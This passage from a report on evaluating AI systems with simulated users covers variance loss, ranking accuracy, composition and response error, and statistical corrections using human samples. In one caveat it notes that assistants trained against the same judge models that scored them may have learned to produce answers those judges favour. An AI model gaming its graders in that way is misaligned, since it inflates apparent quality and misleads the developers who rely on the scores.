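Özkan's profiles described real people, yet their simulated choices still converged. A profile narrows down what someone might do, and the model has to supply the rest. If X is a person's profile and Y is a measure of their behavior, the variation in a population has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Typical answers differ between profiles, and answers also differ among people who share a profile. A model that always gives the typical answer for a profile removes the variation within profiles, even if its average for every group is exactly right.

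This second part is usually larger. In Suchecki and Florès's European data, profile attributes explained 19% of the variation in attitudes, so a model that gave only the typical answer for each profile would produce a standard deviation 44% (√0.19) as large as the real one. Özkan measured a similar 40% to 56% with ordinary prompts. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, did not help.

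A model can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, asked 124 Americans 141 questions each. Demographic similarity explained only about 1.5% of the variation in how similar two people's answers were. When GPT-4o simulated the answers and was given only each person's demographics, the effect was about twice as strong. Adding personality traits, habits and the participants' own accounts of their lives brought the effect close to its level in the real answers, but the share of answers that GPT-4o predicted exactly rose only from 35% to 40%.

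Adding detail to a profile doesn't always improve the simulation. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that more elaborate profiles made simulated people less distinct, and that profiles with only age and gender gave better predictions than detailed customer profiles. The source of the detail may matter, since interviews with the person being simulated did make agents more accurate.

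Simulated users are likely to be least accurate for rare groups. A model needs many examples to learn how much the members of a group differ from one another. If its training data contain few conversations with isolated older people who need an interpreter, it may rely on what others have written about them, which can produce a stereotype, or it may simulate an average user with a few details added from the profile. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies measured how much training text each group had.

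### Whether simulators rank systems correctly

Developers often care more about which of two systems is better than about an exact success rate. A simulator that raised every system's score by the same amount would still rank them correctly. Neither τ-Bench study can test whether simulated users rank systems as real people would, because people used only one agent in each study.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favor of simulators. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for help with math problems or writing, and rated them. GPT-4o then played the users. The researchers used a rank correlation to measure how well the ratings from the real and simulated conversations agreed. It is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relationship.

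With a basic prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for math and 0.55 for writing. When GPT-4o also received a profile of each user's habits and knowledge or preferences, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. With correlations this high, a simulator would typically order three or four out of every five pairs correctly, compared with half by chance. A simulated conversation cost less than 3% as much as a human one.

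These correlations may overstate how well the simulator ranks assistants. The researchers compared 27 groups, each combining an assistant with a difficulty level or type of document, rather than nine overall scores. If real and simulated users both give lower ratings when the problems are harder, the correlation rises even if the simulator can't tell the assistants apart. The profiles also came from the real users' conversations, which a developer testing a new product would not have.

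*KnowSim* (2026) used a similar method but first removed the differences between levels. Its correlations were lower, ranging from 0.08 to 0.49 depending on the task and measure. With only 18 groups per task, most were not statistically significant. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the adjustment may not be the only reason for the lower correlations.

Small differences between assistants' scores are especially hard to interpret. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to rate 18 assistants, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for interaction in writing tasks, and one scored 5.57. The simulator could identify a much weaker assistant, but its ranking of the others is weak evidence of which one people would prefer.

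Rankings become less reliable when developers train a system on the simulator that later evaluates it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators. One simulator was an ordinary model prompted to play a user, and another had been trained on real users' messages. Judge models scored each assistant from 0 to 100, and 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks.

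| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the simulator trained on real messages | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The role-playing simulator showed a 20-point improvement that people did not notice. It also scored the two trained assistants almost equally, although people preferred the one in the last row 57% of the time. The simulator trained on real messages distinguished the two clearly, but it scored one assistant 12 points above the original when people liked it no better. The simulated tests covered more subjects than the human study. They also used the same judges as the training, so the assistants may have learned to produce answers that those judges score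 highly.

Simulators may also misjudge which situations are dangerous. In 26 of 30 combinations of chatbot and medical scenario, Bean and colleagues' simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never. Real people chose correctly somewhat more often in the scenarios where simulated patients succeeded, but the relationship was weak. There was no relationship for identifying conditions, so the simulation couldn't show which illnesses people would fail to recognize.

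Simulators are more useful for finding faults, because a developer can read a failed conversation and check whether the system made a mistake that would matter to a real user. But finding no faults is weak evidence of safety, partly because some simulators correct the system's errors more often than real users do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied conversations in which an assistant had challenged something the user said. A GPT-based simulator disputed the assistant's position 49% of the time when that position was wrong and 21% of the time when it was right. Real users did so 24% and 19% of the time. A simulated patient could therefore dispute dangerous advice that a real patient would accept.

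## How errors in the population change the verdict of a test

Errors in a synthetic population matter to a developer when they change a decision, such as which of two chatbots to release. Whether they do depends on which users each chatbot fails, so a small error can lead the developer to choose the less safe chatbot, while a larger error in the mix of people may not change the choice.

A system's overall failure rate adds up each cell's share of users times its failure rate. The first section split the error in such a sum into composition error and response error. With p(c) and q(c) as cell c's shares of the real and synthetic populations, and m(c) and s(c) as the failure rates among its real and synthetic users, they are the two terms in

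reported rate − true rate = Σ [q(c) − p(c)] m(c) + Σ q(c) [s(c) − m(c)]

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) applies the same split to simulated consumer panels and calls the two parts "wrong WHO" and "wrong WHAT".

### A ranking that reverses

In the hypothetical population from the first section, 6% of people are both older and isolated, but independent draws of age and isolation give only 2%. Suppose system A fails 20% of isolated older users and 1% of everyone else, while system B fails 1.8% of all users. With the true mix, A's failure rate is

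6% × 20% + 94% × 1% = 2.14%

so B is safer. With independent draws, A's rate appears to be

2% × 20% + 98% × 1% = 1.38%

and A looks safer. The developer would release a system that fails isolated older people 11 times as often as the alternative, even though the synthetic users behaved exactly like real ones. The ranking reverses when the share of isolated older users falls below 4.2%, where both systems fail 1.8% of users.

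Response error can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the isolated older synthetic users mention all their medicines without being asked, so A fails only 5% of them. Or suppose they exaggerate their confusion, so A fails 50%. The table assumes that all other simulated failure rates are correct.

| Mix of users | A's simulated failure rate, isolated older users | Composition error (points) | Response error (points) | A's reported overall rate | Apparently safer |
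|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20% | 0 | 0 | 2.14% | B |
| Independent | 20% | −0.76 | 0 | 1.38% | A |
| True | 5% | 0 | −0.90 | 1.24% | A |
| Independent | 5% | −0.76 | −0.30 | 1.08% | A |
| True | 50% | 0 | +1.80 | 3.94% | B |
| Independent | 50% | −0.76 | +0.60 | 1.98% | B |

Correcting the mix can reduce the total error only slightly, or even increase it. When the simulated rate is 5%, the correction removes 0.76 points of composition error but triples the response error, because the badly simulated group now has its full weight. The total error falls only from 1.06 to 0.90 points. When the simulated rate is 50%, the total error rises from 0.16 to 1.80 points, because the two errors had nearly canceled before the correction.

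The split also depends on how the tester defines the cells. If the cells record only age, the independent population has no composition error, since its age distribution is correct. But A fails 6.7% of real older users and only 2.9% of synthetic ones, because too few of the synthetic older users are isolated. The same error of 0.76 points now counts as response error. A tester might then try to fix it by making the language model more realistic, which would not correct the shortage of isolated older users.

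### A limit on the composition error

As the first section noted, the composition error cannot exceed the total variation distance. The limit is tighter when failure rates differ little between cells. The differences q(c) − p(c) add up to zero, so subtracting the lowest failure rate, m_min, from every m(c) leaves the composition error unchanged:

Σ [q(c) − p(c)] m(c) = Σ [q(c) − p(c)] [m(c) − m_min]

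The positive differences add up to the total variation distance, and so do the negative ones. No term in the last bracket can exceed the range between the highest and lowest failure rates. Therefore

|composition error| ≤ total variation distance × (m_max − m_min)

For system A, the limit is 0.08 × 0.19 = 0.0152, or 1.52 points. The actual error is half that, 0.76 points, because half of the misplaced people moved between cells with the same failure rate. For system B, the limit is zero, since it fails every group equally often.

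The formula requires the real failure rates, which a tester usually doesn't have. Simulated rates can make the limit far too low. If A appeared to fail 5% of isolated older users in simulation, the limit would seem to be 0.08 × 0.04, or 0.32 percentage points, less than half the actual composition error. The limit also doesn't cover response error, which depends on how synthetic users within each cell behave.

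The measured distance can be larger with finer cells. For the Korean personas, Song and Hong found that it rose from 1.81 points with broad age groups to 2.65 with five-year groups and 4.21 with single years of age. Some of this increase is random variation in small cells, but part of it comes from differences that the broad groups hid.

The error within a small group can be large even when the overall distance between the real and synthetic populations is low. If a group's share is p(G) in the real population and q(G) in the synthetic one, the distance between the two distributions within the group can be as large as the overall distance divided by the larger of these shares. An overall distance of 1.81 points allows an error of 3.6 points within a group that makes up half the population and 18 points within a group that makes up a tenth, and it sets no useful limit for a group that makes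 up 1%.

### Overall rates and rankings

To estimate an overall failure rate, a tester needs the right mix of simulated users and realistic responses from them. Very small groups hardly affect the overall rate, so the behavior of ordinary users matters most. In the customer service tests by Seshadri and colleagues, switching the model that simulated the customer changed the success rate by up to nine percentage points.

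Rankings are more robust, because an error that affects both systems equally cancels. The composition error in a comparison is

Σ [q(c) − p(c)] [m_A(c) − m_B(c)]

If A's failure rate were one percentage point higher than B's in every cell, no error in the mix could reverse their order. The order can reverse only if each system is better for some users and the true overall difference is smaller than the error caused by the mix. In the example, A is 0.8 points better for most users and 18.2 points worse for isolated older ones, so the overall difference is only 0.34 points.

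Real systems appeal more to some groups of people than to others. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK talked with pairs of anonymous models and chose the better one, and the study used their choices to rank 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some of these differences in rank are probably noise, but a test population with too many young people could still have favored the wrong model.

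This does not happen in every task. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) found almost the same ranking of persuasiveness across age, gender and political groups, although agreement with the overall ranking declined with age.

Comparisons can also remain valid despite response error. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared AI interviewers in simulated and human studies, and the average scores correlated strongly (0.74 to 1) on 10 of 12 measures. A constant error doesn't change a correlation, so this result supports comparisons between interviewers more than the scores themselves. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between interview topics.

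### Gaps between groups

The wrong mix can distort a gap between groups, depending on how the tester defines the groups. In the example with independent draws, A's failure rate is still 19 points higher for isolated older users than for other older users, because the mix doesn't affect either rate. But the gap between all older users and all younger ones shrinks from 5.7 points to 1.9. A generator that weakens the relationship between attributes can therefore make a system look fairer than it is.

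Response errors cancel in a comparison of two groups only if they are the same for both. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, tested how often this happens by having six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. The six models shared 58% of the variation in their errors, and about two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so it cancels when one country is compared with another. Even so, the average error fell only from 19.9 percentage points for a single country's answers to 16.6 for differences between countries.

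The remaining errors may be worst for the groups that a fairness test is meant to protect. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found that detailed personas brought no clear overall improvement and disproportionately distorted the answers of underrepresented subgroups. Models can also exaggerate gaps between groups by relying on a few stereotyped cues. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential persona attributes, the personas explained about half as much variation. They consider synthetic respondents suitable for comparing broad segments, but not for studying differences within a segment.

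High average accuracy does not prevent bias if the errors are related to group membership. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly. A regression using those labels still produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

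### Showing that a system is safe or that it fails

A claim that a system causes no harm is the hardest to support with synthetic users. It requires a population that includes everyone the system might harm, enough tests of each group (which for rare groups can mean thousands), and synthetic users who cause the same difficulties as real ones. Suppressed cells, rare records removed by a privacy method, and overly polite simulations all make a test less likely to reveal harm. With the true mix and realistic responses, a test of 100 users has a 30% chance of missing every failure of system A among isolated older people. Drawing age and isolation independently raises that chance to 67%. If the synthetic users are also too forthcoming, so that A fails only 5% of this group, the chance rises to 90%.

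Showing that a failure exists requires much less of the synthetic population. The mix of users doesn't matter, and one conversation can be enough if a real person could plausibly have it. The main danger is a failure that only an unrealistic user would trigger. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) argues that a simulator should reproduce which interactions fail and how, as well as the overall success rate. Its method, CUE, was the best at matching the type of failure when GPT or Gemini simulated the users. But when Llama simulated them, a baseline labeled "None" came closest to the human success rate of 61%. A simulator with a realistic overall score can therefore still direct developers to the wrong faults.

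### Testing on several populations

One remedy is to repeat the test on several synthetic populations and report the spread of the results. As with the SIPP files, the spread does not reveal an error that all the populations share. If ten populations of 10,000 users each omit the link between age and isolation, almost all of the results will wrongly favor A. Populations from different generators or data sources would be more informative.

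Zerhoudi tested whether disagreement among the six models that played the users could identify estimates that were off by more than 10 percentage points. For differences between countries, the models disagreed more on a bad estimate than on a good one 87% of the time. For answers within a single country, this was true only 71% of the time, because disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

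Sending the most disputed estimates to human participants helped only modestly. Without this step, 63.7% of the differences with a conclusive result were off by more than 10 points. After Zerhoudi set aside the most disputed fifth, 54.8% of the rest were still off by that much. Tigre and Souto therefore treat strong disagreement between models as a reason to abandon a synthetic panel, but never treat agreement as enough reason to trust one.

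Human data from some groups can reveal part of the shared error. Zerhoudi calculated each question's average error in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error in those five countries from 19.4 to 12.9 points, while the models disagreed with each other as much as before.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how far an unknown quantity would have to change to reverse the conclusion. If a developer knows only that 20% of users are older and 10% are isolated, the share who are both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. System A's failure rate could then range from 1% to 2.9%, so the developer cannot tell from these totals whether A or B is safer.

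A is safer only if fewer than 21% of older users are isolated, so the developer needs to estimate that share. If a survey of 200 older users found 60 isolated, the estimate would be 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 36%. B would be safer across that whole interval, provided that the failure rates were correct.

If the failure rates are also uncertain, the developer can vary both. B is safer whenever

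share of isolated older users × (A's failure rate for them − 1%) > 0.8 percentage points

If this group's share is 6%, A's failure rate for it would have to exceed about 14% to change the verdict. The simulated rate is 5%, well below that, but a developer who suspected the synthetic users were too forthcoming would know to test this group with real people.

The missing information may also be the link between failures and a personal attribute. Suppose chat logs show that A fails 6.7% of older users, and a separate survey shows that 30% of older users are isolated, but no dataset records both facts about the same people. If all the failures affected isolated users, A would fail 22% of them and no other older users. If none did, it would fail 10% of the others. The gap between isolated and other older users could therefore be anywhere from −10 to +22 points, and the true gap of 19 points is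 near the top of that range. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) gives methods for calculating the narrowest range that separate datasets allow. Reporting that range, even when it is wide, is more honest than reporting a single number that depends on an untested assumption.

### Correcting simulated results with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to measure and correct the error in a large simulated one. Each person in the human sample uses the system, and so does a synthetic user with the same profile. Let Y be 1 if the system fails the person and 0 otherwise, and let f be the corresponding result for the synthetic user. With n people and a separate set of N synthetic users, the estimate is

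corrected rate = (average f among the N synthetic users) + (average of Y − f among the n people)

The second term estimates the response error and removes it, so the method works even if the simulation is badly biased, as long as the human sample and the synthetic users' profiles come from the same population.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of this estimate as

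Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

If N is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample. A poor simulation can make Y − f vary more than Y itself, in which case the correction makes the estimate less precise than human data alone. A tuned version avoids this by multiplying the simulated results by a number λ:

tuned rate = (average Y) + λ × [(average f among the N) − (average f among the n)]

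The best value of λ is Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)], where the covariance Cov(Y, f) measures how closely the real and simulated results vary together. If they are unrelated, λ is zero and the method uses only the human data.

Suppose a developer tests system A on 200 isolated older people, a synthetic counterpart of each person, and 10,000 other synthetic users meant to represent the same group. A's true failure rate for this group is 20%. It fails 44 of the 200 people (22%) and 14 of their synthetic counterparts (7%), and 10 of those 14 represent people it also fails. It fails 5% of the other synthetic users.

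| Method | Estimated failure rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic users only | 5.0% | 0.2 |
| Human sample only | 22.0% | 2.9 |
| Corrected, without tuning | 20.0% | 2.9 |
| Corrected, with λ = 0.52 | 21.0% | 2.8 |

The synthetic users alone produce a precise but wrong estimate. The correction also slightly lowers the estimate from the human sample, because A failed 7% of the synthetic counterparts of the 200 people sampled but only 5% of synthetic users overall. This suggests the sample happened to include more hard-to-serve people than usual.

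The gain in precision is small. Chen and colleagues show that when N is large, the tuned method reduces the number of people needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between real and simulated results. Here R² is 0.11, so the 200 people give about the same precision as 223 would without the simulation. Halving the human sample would require an R² of 0.5.

### How much human data the correction saves

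Recent studies have found savings of about this size. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied the method to 83 outcomes from two large US surveys. For estimates of averages, conventional machine learning models increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and language models increased it by less. Hullman and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave an effective sample size of at most 11,275. They attribute such modest gains partly to the limits of current models and partly to people, who often answer inconsistently and are hard for any method to predict.

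*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) combined simulated answers to three survey questions with 100 human answers. Simulation alone gave average errors of 35% to 86%, depending on the simulation method. Combining the two sets of answers with a tuned correction reduced the error to between 3% and 5%, but increased the effective sample size by at most 14%. Without tuning, the correction reduced the effective sample size by an average of about a third or more. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from the human answers.

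### Where the correction can fail

The correction does not remove all of the error when the synthetic population has the wrong mix of users. Suppose a developer tests A on the independent population and the simulated failure rate for isolated older users is 5%. The reported overall rate is 1.08%. Correcting it with a human sample from the true population would add 0.90 points on average, giving 1.98%. That rate is high enough to show that B is safer, but it is still 0.16 points too low. Reweighting the synthetic users to the true mix would remove the rest of the error.

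A biased human sample is a more serious problem. Isolated people may be less likely to join a study, and those who do may be unusually comfortable with technology. Tigre and Souto propose a correction, but it requires records of everyone the researchers invited, including those who declined. It also assumes these records account for any link between people's willingness to take part and their results. In simulations where participation depended on the unknown answers, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

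An overall correction can also make results worse for particular groups. In the example with the true mix, adding 0.90 points to everyone's simulated failure rate would correct the average. But it would raise the rate for most users from the correct 1% to 1.9%, and bring the rate for isolated older users only to 5.9%, when it should be 20%. Tigre and Souto cite a case from Krsteski and colleagues in which an overall correction increased the bias for women by 58.5% while reducing it for non-Hispanic White people by 44.7%.

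Each important group therefore needs its own correction, and usually its own human sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) presents a method that reduces the human data each correction needs by learning from related tests how automated scores differ from human ones. The paper uses it to study whether language models answered election questions differently after learning about a user's demographics or politics. GPT-5 mini rated how much the answers differed, and human ratings corrected its scores. The final correction still used human ratings from the comparison being studied, so errors in the related tests would not bias the result. However, the method improves on ordinary tuning only when the relationship between automated and human scores is nonlinear.

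Changing the question can reduce the amount of human data needed far more than the correction does. Suppose real people use both A and B, and the two systems' failures are unrelated. Detecting the overall difference of 0.34 points with 80% probability would require about 26,000 people. With an R² of 0.11 between the real and simulated differences, the correction would reduce this to about 23,000. Detecting that A is worse for isolated older people would require about 40 members of that group, because the difference there is 18.2 points.
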